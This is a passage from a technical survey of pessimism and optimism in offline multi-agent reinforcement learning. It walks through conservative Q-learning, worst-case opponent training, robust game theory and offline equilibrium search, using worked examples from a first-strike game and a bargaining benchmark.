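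*Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem can occur even when the agents know the reward function perfectly, so a shortage of data need not be the cause. In one game, each of two agents picks a number and both receive the product. Each agent improves its choice by responding to the numbers its partner picked in the data, a procedure called Best Response Under Data. In one dataset, spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first agent's numbers happened to average −0.02 and the second's 0.04. The first agent learned to go up because its partner's average was positive, and the second learned to go down because its partner's was negative. The product therefore became more and more negative wherever they started.

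More varied data can make things worse. In another of Tilbury and colleagues' games, the best outcomes come when both agents choose about 0.61 or both choose about −0.61. If every recorded choice is 0.61, the agents learn to choose 0.61. If the recorded choices still average 0.61 but have a standard deviation of 1, the agents learn to choose 0.24, according to the paper's formula, and the shared reward drops from about 0.56 to 0.15. An agent that has to suit a wide range of past partners learns a cautious choice that doesn't suit its actual partner.

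Tilbury and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on entries whose recorded actions resemble what the agents currently do. *CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) goes further and generates artificial data. It trains a diffusion model, which produces examples by gradually removing noise, on the recorded encounters and steers it toward the agents' current policies. Each agent then practices with an approximation of its partners' current behavior instead of assuming they will act well. This requires access to the partners' policies, which Jiang and Lu's agents don't have. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions a follow-up method, OTC, that corrects the recorded probabilities with a limited amount of new experience.

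Being hopeful about a partner also doesn't help an agent predict which of two equally good plans the partner will follow. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) uses a game in which two agents score 1 if they go in the same direction and 0 otherwise. In its least favorable dataset, the first agent went left 75 percent of the time and the second went right 75 percent of the time. If each agent responds to the other's recorded behavior, the first goes right, the second goes left, and they score 0. If each assumes the other will go the same way it does, both directions are worth 1 and neither agent has a reason to prefer one.

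### Caution in larger teams

Own-value pessimism also causes problems as teams grow. *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning got worse as agents were added to a cooperative task in which they had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Adding agents did not have this effect in a non-cooperative version of the task. The paper attributes the decline to coordination failures and to policies that get stuck at mediocre actions.

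Its solution, OMAR, keeps the conservative value estimates but changes how each agent searches them for good actions. In a later comparison on a half-cheetah controlled by several agents, OMAR scored 80 with mediocre data, while conservative Q-learning with independent agents scored 50. With expert data, the scores were 114 and 64. At least some of the loss therefore comes from the search, and reducing pessimism isn't the only way to recover it.

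That comparison is from Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, who studied what happens if one treats the whole team as a single agent and penalizes rare combinations of actions. Let D be the amount by which conservative Q-learning underestimates one agent's policy when α is 1. For a team of n agents who choose independently, each with the same D, the shortfall is

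(1 + D)ⁿ − 1

Suppose each agent always takes an action that made up half of its recorded choices, so that D is 1. The shortfall is then 1 for one agent, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. It grows because the exact combination of actions becomes rarer as agents are added, even though each agent's own action is common.

Shao and colleagues instead calculate a separate penalty for each agent, varying that agent's action while keeping the others' recorded actions, and then average the penalties. In the example, the shortfall stays at 1 for any number of agents. They call this method counterfactual because it considers what one agent might have done with the others' actions unchanged.

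The difference was large in StarCraft battles. With expert data, agents trained with the team-wide penalty won 58 percent of games on one map and 1 percent or fewer on two others, where agents trained by simple imitation won 82 and 60 percent. Agents trained with the counterfactual penalty won 99, 84 and 70 percent on the same three maps. Team size can't fully explain the team-wide penalty's poor results, because the learning side has five agents on both the first map and one of the two where the penalty failed. Shao and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the map.

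The counterfactual penalty still makes agents cautious about the team's own actions, and it doesn't make them more hopeful about one another. Tilbury and colleagues list Shao's algorithm among those that use Best Response Under Data. *Who Matters Matters* proposes another refinement that sets each agent's caution according to how far the agent strays from the data and how important it is to the team.

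Some caution does seem to protect coordination. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) compared many combinations of methods in 16,384 training runs. How the program combined the agents' values and how it turned values into policies mattered much more than how it learned the values. Policies trained to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on the valuable ones, were more reliable than policies trained to maximize estimated value while a second term kept them near the data. Policies of the second kind often took slightly unfamiliar actions, and even these could ruin the team's performance. The comparison excluded explicit penalties like the one in conservative Q-learning, so it provides little evidence about how strong such penalties should be.

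### Optimism about partners as a taste for risk

Researchers used optimism about partners in cooperative learning well before they applied it to fixed data. While its partners are still experimenting, an agent can infer little about its own action from a bad result. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes lenient Q-learning, in which an agent sometimes ignores results that would lower its estimate of an action's value. The agent often ignores them for actions it has rarely tried, and does so less as it gains experience, because otherwise it would keep mistaking good luck for a good action. An offline agent gets no new experience from which to judge when to stop being lenient.

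Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this kind of optimism a mathematical basis. Instead of the ordinary average over what might happen, their approach uses

(1/β) × log E[exp(β × Q)]

When β is close to 0, this is the ordinary average, and as β grows, the best outcomes count for more. This is equivalent to the agent imagining a better joint policy than the current one, with a penalty for how far the two differ. Risk aversion is linked to worst-case beliefs in the same way, but in the opposite direction. In the first-strike game at p = 0.25, a β of 0.1 raises the value of Wait from 5 to about 7.6 and the value of Strike from 6 to about 6.5, so the agent waits. Wait gains more because its two outcomes are further apart.

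Applying the formula to the recorded frequencies in Jiang and Lu's matrix game again shows that moderate optimism can be worse than none. For β below about 0.3, both agents keep their old choices and get 5. Between about 0.3 and 1.4, only agent 1 switches and they get 1. Above that, both switch and they get 6. So optimism can work without normalization, but only if it is strong enough to make agent 2, which has the worse record, switch too.

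Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on agents that can keep practicing. On a small grid, the meeting point with the highest reward carried a penalty of 10 if one agent missed it slightly, while another point was safer but less rewarding. Ordinary learners mostly settled on the safer point and optimistic ones on the best. In a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best optimistic version scored 169.2 on average and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. The difference is small, though the optimistic results varied less between runs.

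Other researchers want teams to be more careful about bad luck. *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) combines conservative Q-learning with conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, to plan routes for drones that collect data from sensors. The drones avoided risky routes and had the best worst-case results among the methods compared. This caution makes sense when the danger comes from the environment, but if drones that learn independently can't tell bad luck from a partner's mistakes, the same objective also makes them more pessimistic about each other.

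Eldeeb and colleagues list Jiang and Lu's method among those that learn conservative estimates. That description fits how the method treats the agent's own actions, but the method is optimistic about other agents' actions.

### When the other agent has different aims

All the methods above for making agents more hopeful assume a shared reward, so a partner that gets better at pursuing its own interests also makes good outcomes more likely for the agent. Zhang and colleagues state this condition explicitly. Lee and colleagues note that the standard tests for offline teams also rely on shared rewards, and they call for tests that mix cooperation with competition.

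The first-strike game is an intermediate case, because the players have separate payoffs but both like mutual waiting best. Suppose the other side struck in 40 percent of the recorded encounters. Wait then averages 2 and Strike 4.8, so an agent that goes by the averages will strike. Jiang and Lu's formula works only with positive numbers. Adding 11 to every payoff, applying both of their changes and then subtracting 11 makes Wait worth 9.1 and Strike 5.1, so the agent waits. If both sides learn this way, they both wait and each gets 10.

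However, the result depends on the constant. Adding 30 instead of 11 makes Wait worth 3.3 and Strike worth 4.5, so the agent strikes. Normalization has set the chance of an attack at one half, and value deviation is now too weak to offset that. The agent would strike even if the other side had attacked only once in a thousand encounters, as long as the record showed both responses to each of the agent's actions. Normalization, which helps teammates agree, can thus have the same effect as pessimism about an opponent's intentions, even when the opponent is peaceful. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the choice doesn't depend on the constant, because adding a number to every payoff raises every value by the same amount.

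The version that waits has the opposite weakness. If the other side keeps attacking 40 percent of the time, the agent earns 2 per encounter instead of a possible 4.8. A player with the payoffs of the first-strike game has no reason to exploit the agent's waiting. But if a surprise attack were worth 12 to the other side instead of 8, it would attack every time, and the hopeful agent would lose 10 per encounter. Without new data, the agent would never learn that its hope was misplaced. In games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a rival that improves makes the agent's good outcomes rarer, so value deviation shifts the probabilities in the wrong direction.

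## Training against the worst opponent the data allow

An agent that hopes for better partners can lose heavily when the other side has aims of its own. The opposite approach is to train against the worst opponent that the data don't rule out. In the first-strike game, this keeps an agent peaceful in situations where it has mostly seen its opponent wait, but makes it attack in any situation new to it.

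### When other players are part of the environment

A learner that treats other agents as part of its environment can still be pessimistic about them. Its transition function gives the probability of each next situation after an action, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) explains that this function includes whatever the other agents might do. A learner that plans for the worst transition function therefore also plans for the worst behavior by everyone else.

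Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train an agent against a worst-case environment. The program first learns a model that predicts the next situation and reward from the record. It then alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent improves its policy using the record and encounters simulated with the model. In the second, the program adjusts the model to minimize

λ × (value of the agent's policy in the model) − (average log-probability of the recorded outcomes)

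The second term keeps the model accurate where there are data. Elsewhere only the first term matters, so training pushes the model toward predicting the outcomes that are worst for the agent. Rigter and colleagues contrast their method, which changes the prediction of what will happen, with earlier methods that subtract a penalty from the reward when an action is unfamiliar.

On twelve sets of recordings from simulated robots, the method scored a total of 826 with the adversarial step and 694 without it, while conservative Q-learning scored 767. On six tasks in which a robot had to navigate a maze, however, the method scored 67 and conservative Q-learning scored 304. On some sets of recordings, the method worked best with λ set to zero. None of these tests included a second agent.

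Suppose an agent trained this way has a record of the first-strike game in which it always waited and the other side attacked a quarter of the time. In the model, the value of Wait has to stay near 5, its average in the record. There are no data on Strike, so the other side can be modeled as always striking back, which makes Strike worth 0, and the agent waits. If it had always struck in the record, Strike would stay near 6 and Wait would drop to −10, so it would strike. Conservative Q-learning would lead to the same choices, although here the pessimism is about the opponent.

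The players move at the same time, yet this imagined opponent attacks a quarter of the time if the agent waits and every time if the agent strikes. No real opponent could do that without seeing the agent's move first.

### Two worst cases at once

*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) addresses two problems. The data may be too limited to show exactly how the environment works, so the method includes every model in a confidence region, a set of models that fit the data reasonably well. The environment may also be different when the agent acts, as when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world, so the method includes altered versions of each model too. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all these models.

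More data shrink the confidence region but not the set of alterations. In the cases Blanchet and colleagues work out, the gap between the learned policy's performance and that of the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. This requires the data to cover the situations the best robust policy would encounter, including those in the altered environments.

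Two mild forms of pessimism can together lead an agent to attack when neither would alone. Suppose the other side attacked in 10 of 100 recorded encounters. If the agent plans for the top of a 95 percent confidence interval, it assumes an attack rate of almost 16 percent and waits, because this is just below the 1/6 at which it would strike. If it takes the 10 percent as exact but allows for a later rise of 5 percentage points, it plans for 15 percent and also waits. With both allowances, it plans for 21 percent and strikes. With 1,000 attacks in 10,000 encounters, the confidence interval is narrower, so both allowances together come to just under 16 percent and the agent would wait.

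That example treats the opponent as part of the environment, whereas Blanchet and colleagues' version for several players keeps the two separate. It varies what follows from each combination of actions, while each player takes the others' policies as given. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, vary the outcomes and the other players' policies together, so that each player in effect faces a single adversary who controls both the environment and the other players. They consider this more realistic because people in experiments seem to apply their caution to the overall result of what others may do, rather than to each possible action separately.

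The choice between these versions matters a great deal in the first-strike game. Suppose p is 0.1, the possible outcomes are the game's payoffs, and the adversary can move a share σ of the probability from better outcomes to worse ones.

| What the adversary can change | σ at which the agent strikes |
|---|---|
| The outcome of each pair of actions, as in Blanchet and colleagues | None |
| The overall outcome of the agent's action, as in Shi and colleagues | Above 0.4 |
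| Only how often the other side strikes | Above 0.067 |

In the first row, the adversary turns every payoff R into (1 − σ)R − 10σ, which shrinks the gap between the two actions but never reverses it. In the second, the adversary takes 20σ from Wait and 18σ from Strike, because even a successful strike can now end in the worst outcome. In the third, it takes 20σ from Wait but only 8σ from Strike. A general fear that things will go wrong therefore favors striking only slightly, and much less than a specific fear of being attacked.

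### Opponents that match the record

In *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) assume the worst only about how the opponent will behave. Their agent has a record of one particular opponent's behavior and can practice in the game, but not against that opponent, like a football team that prepares for a match by watching recordings. If the agent practiced against a program trained to imitate the opponent, it might learn to exploit weaknesses the real opponent doesn't have, because the imitation may be wrong in situations that aren't in the record.

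Wu and colleagues instead choose the policy that solves

maximize over the agent's policies: the minimum, over all dataset-consistent opponents, of the agent's average total reward

A dataset-consistent opponent acts exactly like the real one in every recorded situation. It can do anything at all in the others.

An encounter may start in recorded situations and then leave them. The within-dataset return is the reward the agent collects before the encounter first leaves the recorded situations, and the off-dataset return is the reward it collects afterwards. All opponents consistent with the data act identically up to that point, so the within-dataset return is the same against each of them. Assuming the worst of these opponents therefore affects only the off-dataset return.

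The agent should take an action outside the record if it can earn more that way even against the worst opponent. Wu and colleagues call this risk-free deviation. Conservative Q-learning can't look for such actions because it has only the record. Wu and colleagues' agent can try them in the game, so the only thing it doesn't know is how the opponent will respond.

If the opponent doesn't change and the agent solves the problem exactly, the agent will do at least as well against the real opponent as against the worst opponent consistent with the data. A method that only stays close to the data gives up the chance to deviate from it safely.

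Their practical algorithm, constrained self-play, trains two programs against each other. One learns the agent's policy. The other is the opponent model, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, minus a penalty for failing to imitate the recorded behavior. The penalty replaces the requirement of an exact match. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in the agent's worst-case return is at most

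R × √(2δ) × (1 + 2γδ / (1 − γ)²)

R is the largest possible size of a return, positive or negative. δ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the opponent model and the real opponent in recorded situations. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. When γ = 0.99, the bound is about 4 percent of R for δ = 0.0001, but 28 times R for δ = 0.01, which guarantees nothing. So the theorem is useful for far-sighted agents only if the model imitates the opponent extremely accurately.

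### A race in a maze

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze in which two players race to squares that carry rewards. The first to arrive gets the reward and the other loses the same amount. The agent can head for squares worth 1, 16 or 256, and the opponent for squares worth 4 or 64.

In the first case, the opponent reacts to what the agent does. If the agent heads for 16, the opponent goes for 4 and gets there first. If the agent heads for 256, the opponent goes for 64 and wins. Otherwise it stays where it is. The recordings come only from games in which the agent's side headed for 256, so the opponent goes for 64 in all of them. In the second case, the opponent goes for 64 whatever the agent does, and the recordings include games in which the agent's side headed for 16.

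| Method | Case 1, in training | Case 1, real opponent | Case 2, real opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice against an imitation | 16 | −4 | 16 |
| Self-play without the record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Following the record | −64 | −64 | 16 |
| Constrained self-play | 1 | 1 | 16 |

In the first case, the agent that practiced against an imitation expected the opponent to keep going for 64, so it headed for 16 and lost 4. The agent trained by constrained self-play prepared for an opponent who might turn toward 4, and took the safe 1. In the second case, the record showed that going for 16 was safe, so the agent trained by constrained self-play took it. The agent trained by self-play without the record still prepared for a stronger opponent and again took 1.

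The safe choice in the first case did not appear in the record, so pessimism about the opponent made the agent depart from recorded behavior, whereas conservative Q-learning would have favored following it. Pessimism about the opponent could also make an agent depart from the record of a long war if it had a peaceful option that was safe whatever the enemy did, but waiting in the first-strike game is not safe in that sense.

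### Results on robots and football

In one of Wu and colleagues' larger tests, a simulated humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. Runners trained with constrained self-play won 65 to 88 percent of the time against four different blockers. Those that practiced against an imitation won 46 to 72 percent of the time, and those that used self-play without the record won 52 to 60 percent.

The football tests covered four scenarios with five opponents each. Constrained self-play had the highest win rate in 17 of the 20 combinations and tied for the highest in one more. In one defensive scenario, it won 93 percent of the time against the first opponent, compared with 70 percent for practice against an imitation and 55 percent for self-play without the record.

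On average, these agents did better against the real football opponents than against the opponent models from training. Wu and colleagues explain that the worst-case model tends to be stronger than the real opponent. So the agents were too pessimistic about their opponents and still won more often. This may be because preparing for a stronger rival in football also helps against a weaker one, but an agent that prepares for an attack by striking first gets no such benefit.

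Wu and colleagues also tested an older method, RNR, on a predator-prey chase. RNR assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy with a fixed probability and otherwise behaves like the imitation. Constrained self-play did better at every probability they tried. It allows for departures from the imitation mainly where there are no data, whereas RNR allows for them equally everywhere.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations in the first-strike game

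Suppose two neighbors play the first-strike game in many different situations. The record covers ordinary border patrols, during which the other side attacked 5 percent of the time. Every dataset-consistent opponent therefore attacks 5 percent of the time during patrols, so Wait is worth 9 and Strike 7.6, and the agent waits. How often the agent itself struck in the past doesn't affect this choice, because only the opponent's behavior has to match the record. Under conservative Q-learning, a record in which the agent often struck could make it attack a peaceful neighbor.

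Then a warning satellite fails, which never happened in the data. The worst opponent consistent with the data now attacks for certain, because an attack lowers the agent's payoff whatever the agent does. Wait is worth −10 and Strike 0, so the agent strikes. If its neighbor uses the same method and also has no data on satellite failures, it strikes too. Both get 0 instead of the 10 they would get if both waited, even though each has nearly always seen the other wait.

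An agent that plans ahead would also avoid unfamiliar situations. A patrol is worth 9 and an unfamiliar encounter 0, so the agent would refuse a joint troop withdrawal if nobody had tried one before. After a war in which the other side attacked 90 percent of the time, a familiar encounter is worth 0.8 to the agent if it strikes. An untried truce is worth 0, so it keeps fighting. It would accept the truce if someone, such as peacekeepers, could guarantee it more than 0.8 whatever the enemy did.

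With constrained self-play, the agent may attack even in familiar situations if the penalty is too small. Suppose the record contains a single situation, in which the other side attacked 10 percent of the time. The penalty is a weight times the average negative log-probability that the opponent model gives to the recorded actions. In equilibrium, the agent always waits if the weight is above about 42, always attacks if it is below about 17, and mixes the two in between. With a low weight, the opponent model's reward for hurting the agent exceeds its penalty for imitating badly, so its attack probability rises above 1/6. Multiplying the payoffs by ten would multiply both thresholds by ten.

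### Why a negated reward suits some games and not others

In a zero-sum game such as chess, the opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's, so an opponent model trained on that negated reward plays like a strong opponent. All the competitive tests above are zero-sum or close to it. In the first-strike game, training on the negated reward gives the opponent model a motive that the real opponent doesn't have.

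| The agent's action | Other side's true gain from striking instead of waiting | Gain under the negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | −2 | 20 |
| Strikes | 10 | 8 |

The agent's negated reward is a fairly accurate model of the opponent's reward when the agent attacks, but a very inaccurate one when the agent is peaceful, because it treats the opponent's small loss from attacking as a large gain. The model is therefore least accurate when the agent is deciding whether peace is possible.

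This problem is much older than offline learning. Michael Littman's minimax-Q algorithm, from 1994, learns a value for each pair of actions and rates a situation by the most the agent can guarantee itself against the worst response. His friend-or-foe Q-learning, from 2001, lets the designer label each other agent a friend or a foe. It uses the minimax rule for a foe and assumes that a friend will help bring about the agent's best outcome. In the first-strike game, the agent strikes if the other side is labeled a foe and waits if it is labeled a friend, however often the other side has attacked before. Wu and colleagues' method uses the opponent's record where there is one and treats the opponent as a foe everywhere else.

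*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that training an adversary on its partner's negated reward can fail in cooperative games. In a small example, the adversary has one action that gives both players −1 whatever its partner does. An adversary trained to minimize its partner's reward always picks that action, and the partner learns nothing useful because no response helps. The paper calls this self-sabotage.

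As a remedy, they require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have. The adversary in the example can no longer use the sabotaging action, and its partner learns to mix two actions evenly, which guarantees the partner an average of 0.5 against any rational adversary. The requirement changes nothing in zero-sum games.

The requirement wouldn't prevent a first strike either. Striking is the best response to a player who strikes, so a rational opponent might strike out of fear that the agent will. To rule out the attack, one would also have to limit what the opponent can believe about the agent. The requirement alone would be enough if mutual striking were worth −15 instead of 0, because striking would then never be a best response.

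*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different idea of robustness, in which an agent stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. In the first-strike game, an agent trained with constrained self-play stops cooperating if it merely lacks evidence that the other agent will cooperate.

### Robustness and cooperation

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study how robust learning affects cooperation. In their stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 5 if the partner joins and −5 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 2. Hunting stag has the higher average payoff if the partner is more than 70 percent likely to join. If a player subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each action's average payoff, this threshold rises, because only the payoff from hunting stag is uncertain.

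With a multiple of 0.1, it rises to about 74 percent. The paper's formula also gives an increase, but a much smaller one, because it divides by the range of the payoffs, which doesn't follow from the paper's own definitions. Like other forms of risk aversion, this one can also cause a first strike. At p = 0.1, any multiple above about 0.22 makes the agent attack.

Ganguly and colleagues propose applying the caution to learning instead of to payoffs. When the partner is hard to predict, their agent learns less from each result of hunting stag, so a few accidental defections don't end its cooperation. The parameter β sets how much less it learns.

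The experiments don't settle whether this works. In the main test, agents with β = 1 learned to hunt stag steadily, while ordinary learners did so about 63 percent of the time. But in another test with very erratic partners, the paper reports that cooperation fell to about half with β at 1 or 2. It calls β = 1 risk-seeking in the first test and risk-averse in the second. The partner in the main test chose its strategy at random, so it would have joined the hunt about half the time. With the payoffs above, hunting stag would earn 0 on average and hunting hare 2, so the agents that cooperated more would have earned less.

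Lanzetti, Fricker and Bolognani (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, study players who each guard against the worst behavior within a certain distance of what the others do in equilibrium. At a distance of zero this gives an ordinary equilibrium, and at a large enough distance it gives maxmin play, where each player guards against anything the others could do. In examples that included two-player games, congestion and competition between firms, this caution often raised everyone's equilibrium payoffs. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) reports a similar effect in games where each player's costs depend on the combined behavior of all players.

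In the first-strike game, mutual waiting already gives both players their highest payoff, so this kind of caution can't improve on it. But a small amount does no harm. If each player expects the other to wait and guards against an attack probability of up to 10 percent, both still wait. If they guard against a probability above 1/6 (about 17 percent), mutual waiting is no longer an equilibrium and both strike.

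## Offline search for equilibria in a bargaining game

Game-solving algorithms look for an equilibrium by choosing strategies for all the players at once, whereas an agent that prepares for the worst opponent chooses only its own. A player's regret is the amount it could gain by deviating alone, so everyone's regret is zero in an equilibrium. To find an equilibrium from a fixed record of play, an algorithm has to estimate what players would have earned by deviating, but the record may contain no such deviations.

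### Data on deviations

A single agent can learn a good policy from data that cover that policy well. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that covering an equilibrium is not enough to find it. In their example, the row player receives the amount shown and the column player pays it:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Bottom** | no data | 0.75 |

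The only equilibrium is Top against Left if the missing payment is 0, and Bottom against Right if it is 1. The record covers both combinations, but we could not determine which one is the equilibrium from more data of the same kind. The safest answer is for both players to randomize evenly, which leaves a combined regret of 0.25 in either case.

Finding an equilibrium from offline data requires unilateral coverage, which means the data must include the equilibrium and also every combination in which one player deviates while the other keeps to it. Cui and Du prove that this condition is sufficient in two-player zero-sum games, and that no weaker condition on the data is sufficient in general.

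In the first-strike game, unilateral coverage of mutual waiting requires examples of mutual waiting and of each side attacking while the other waits, but not of both sides attacking. A record of unbroken peace is not enough, because it is equally consistent with a game in which a surprise attack yields 8 and peace is stable and with one in which a surprise attack yields 12 and both sides would rather attack.

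### Low estimates for strategies and high estimates for deviations

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, independently reached a similar coverage condition and gave an algorithm for zero-sum games. It works backward from the last move. At each step it estimates the value of every combination of actions and makes two copies of the estimates. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the copy for the player who wants a high value, and adds the same margin to the copy for the player who wants a low value. It solves the game separately for each copy and takes each player's strategy from the copy that is pessimistic for that player.

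If every combination of actions has its own estimate, the margin is β/√(n + 1), where n is how often the combination occurs in the record and β sets the degree of caution. In Cui and Du's example, a large enough β makes the row player assume the missing payment is 0 and choose Top, which guarantees at least 0.25. The column player assumes the payment is 1 and chooses Right, so that it never pays more than 0.75. But Top against Right is not an equilibrium in either version of the game. Each player would gain 0.25 by switching, so their combined regret is twice what it would be if they randomized.

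The margins apply pessimism about a player's own value to each player in turn. The algorithm also assumes the worst about the opponent, which is realistic in a zero-sum game.

When players' interests partly overlap, one player's loss no longer measures the other's gain, so the algorithm needs estimates for everyone. Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, choose the joint strategy that minimizes

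sum over all players of (high estimate of the best deviation − low estimate of the current strategy)

With high probability, the true total regret is no larger than this. As far as they know, theirs was the first offline learning algorithm to use optimistic estimates. They also compute the margin for a whole strategy at once, so the amount of data needed grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of the product. For ten players with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is almost 10 million.

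Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, build similar bounds by keeping every value function that fits the data reasonably well and taking the highest and lowest values among them. They show that some games need much less data than unilateral coverage suggests. In one of their examples, every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff by 0.25. Once the learner can tell from the data that a deviation is a mistake, it doesn't need to know exactly how bad it is. If the equilibrium made up 90 percent of the data and each deviation 0.1 percent, reaching an error of 0.01 would take on the order of 11,000 entries instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

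### Tempted opponents and hostile opponents

A high estimate of what others could gain by deviating makes an agreement look less secure, but it differs from opponent pessimism because it assumes that the others act on their own payoffs. In the first-strike game, a player who attacks a waiting player loses 2 points, so an algorithm given the payoffs treats mutual waiting as stable, however much damage the attack would do. An opponent trained on a negated reward would attack despite the loss.

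The high estimates also apply to every player, including the one the algorithm is choosing a strategy for. They only make some joint strategies look less stable than others. They don't raise the probability that anyone will attack or make the algorithm strike first in anticipation of an attack.

This can even favor peace. Suppose the record contains 900 mutual waits, 900 mutual strikes and no one-sided attacks, and the only other information is that no payoff exceeds 12. Let the margin for a combination recorded n times be 5/√n, which is about 0.17 here. A player who leaves mutual waiting might earn 12 instead of as little as 9.83, so the estimated regret is 2.17 per player. A player who leaves mutual striking might earn 12 instead of as little as −0.17, so the estimated regret is 12.17. The algorithm selects mutual waiting because players who already earn nearly the maximum could gain little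 by deviating.

The preference can reverse when there is some data on every combination. Suppose there are 900 examples of mutual striking and 25 of each of the other three combinations, which gives margins of 0.17 and 1. Mutual waiting is now worth between 9 and 11, and its estimated regret is 2 per player because the learner has to allow for the whole range. Mutual striking is worth between −0.17 and 0.17, and its estimated regret is 0.33. The algorithm therefore picks mutual striking, even though, according to the data, both players would earn at least 8.8 points more by waiting. Both are equilibria with a true regret of zero, so the algorithm's choice between them depends on how much data it has on each.

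### How COffeE-PSRO searches for strategies

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) combines these ideas in an algorithm called COffeE-PSRO. It extends Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which builds a list of strategies over several rounds. In each round, PSRO plays the listed strategies against one another in a simulator and records the average payoffs in a table. A solver uses the table to choose a mixture of strategies. Reinforcement learning then trains a good response to that mixture, and PSRO adds the response to the list.

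Offline there is no simulator, so COffeE-PSRO trains an ensemble of four neural networks on the record to predict how the game continues and what the players earn. The largest disagreement between any two networks about the rewards, written ρ, serves as the measure of uncertainty. When the program trains a new strategy, it replaces the reward at each step with

average predicted reward − λρ

This is own-value pessimism, as in the single-agent methods, and λ sets its strength.

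Another term accounts for the other player's possible replies. In a fraction α of the training episodes, the other player acts at random and the program trains the strategy only to keep ρ low. This favors strategies for which the networks can predict the outcome of almost any reply. α falls to zero over the first ten rounds.

In the first-strike game, the effect would again depend on the data. If the data included mutual waits and one-sided attacks but few mutual strikes, the term would favor waiting, because the networks would have learned what follows from waiting, whether the other side waits or attacks. The term would favor striking if mutual waits were the rare combination instead.

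The solver is also pessimistic. Standard replicator dynamics gradually increases the share of strategies that earn more than the current mixture. Nguyen and Wellman's version, Robust Replicator Dynamics (R2D), uses the bounds of Zhang and colleagues (2023) but replaces the proven limits with the highest and lowest predictions in the ensemble. A strategy gains share if it might do much better than the current mixture, and loses share if some alternative might do much better than it. R2D aims to find a mixture with low worst-case regret, but neither solver is guaranteed to converge.

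### Regret in the bargaining game

Nguyen and Wellman tested the algorithm on a game in which two players divide five to seven items of three types. Each player has private values for the items. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and the payoffs shrink by 1 percent with each round. If they have no deal after ten turns, both get zero. The whole pool is worth roughly 17.5 points to a player on average.

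Each dataset contained 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games. In half of them, the players acted at random, and in the other half they followed a mixture of five approximate equilibria that ordinary PSRO had found with a simulator. To measure regret, Nguyen and Wellman trained new responses in the real game and added up what the two players could gain by switching to them.

They compared COffeE-PSRO with a version of PSRO that uses the same learned model without any caution, and with one that also imitates the recorded players part of the time. The table gives the average regret over ten trials (lower is better) and its standard deviation. The ordinary solver chose the final mixture in every case.

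| Recorded games | COffeE-PSRO with R2D | No added caution | Partial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random | 4.23 ± 0.77 | 5.09 ± 1.19 | 3.85 ± 0.54 |
| 1,000 random | 2.40 ± 0.55 | 3.74 ± 2.10 | 2.96 ± 1.07 |
| 2,000 random | 1.66 ± 0.57 | 3.28 ± 2.16 | 2.83 ± 1.12 |
| 500 equilibrium | 2.02 ± 0.40 | 2.38 ± 0.55 | 2.82 ± 0.38 |
| 1,000 equilibrium | 1.10 ± 0.32 | 1.19 ± 0.29 | 1.92 ± 0.19 |
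| 2,000 equilibrium | 0.88 ± 0.35 | 1.40 ± 0.79 | 1.92 ± 0.49 |

Caution helped most when the recorded players acted at random, which is when the data contain the least information about good strategies. With 1,000 games of equilibrium play, it made almost no difference, and when R2D also chose the final mixture, COffeE-PSRO did slightly worse than the version without caution (1.22 against 1.01). With only 500 games of random play, partial imitation had the lowest regret. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that the algorithm can't learn where to be cautious from so little data.

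The results for 2,000 random games show what each part contributed:

| | Ordinary solver | R2D |
|---|---|---|
| **No uncertainty terms** | 3.28 ± 2.16 | 2.24 ± 0.84 |
| **With uncertainty terms** | 3.15 ± 2.09 | 1.66 ± 0.57 |

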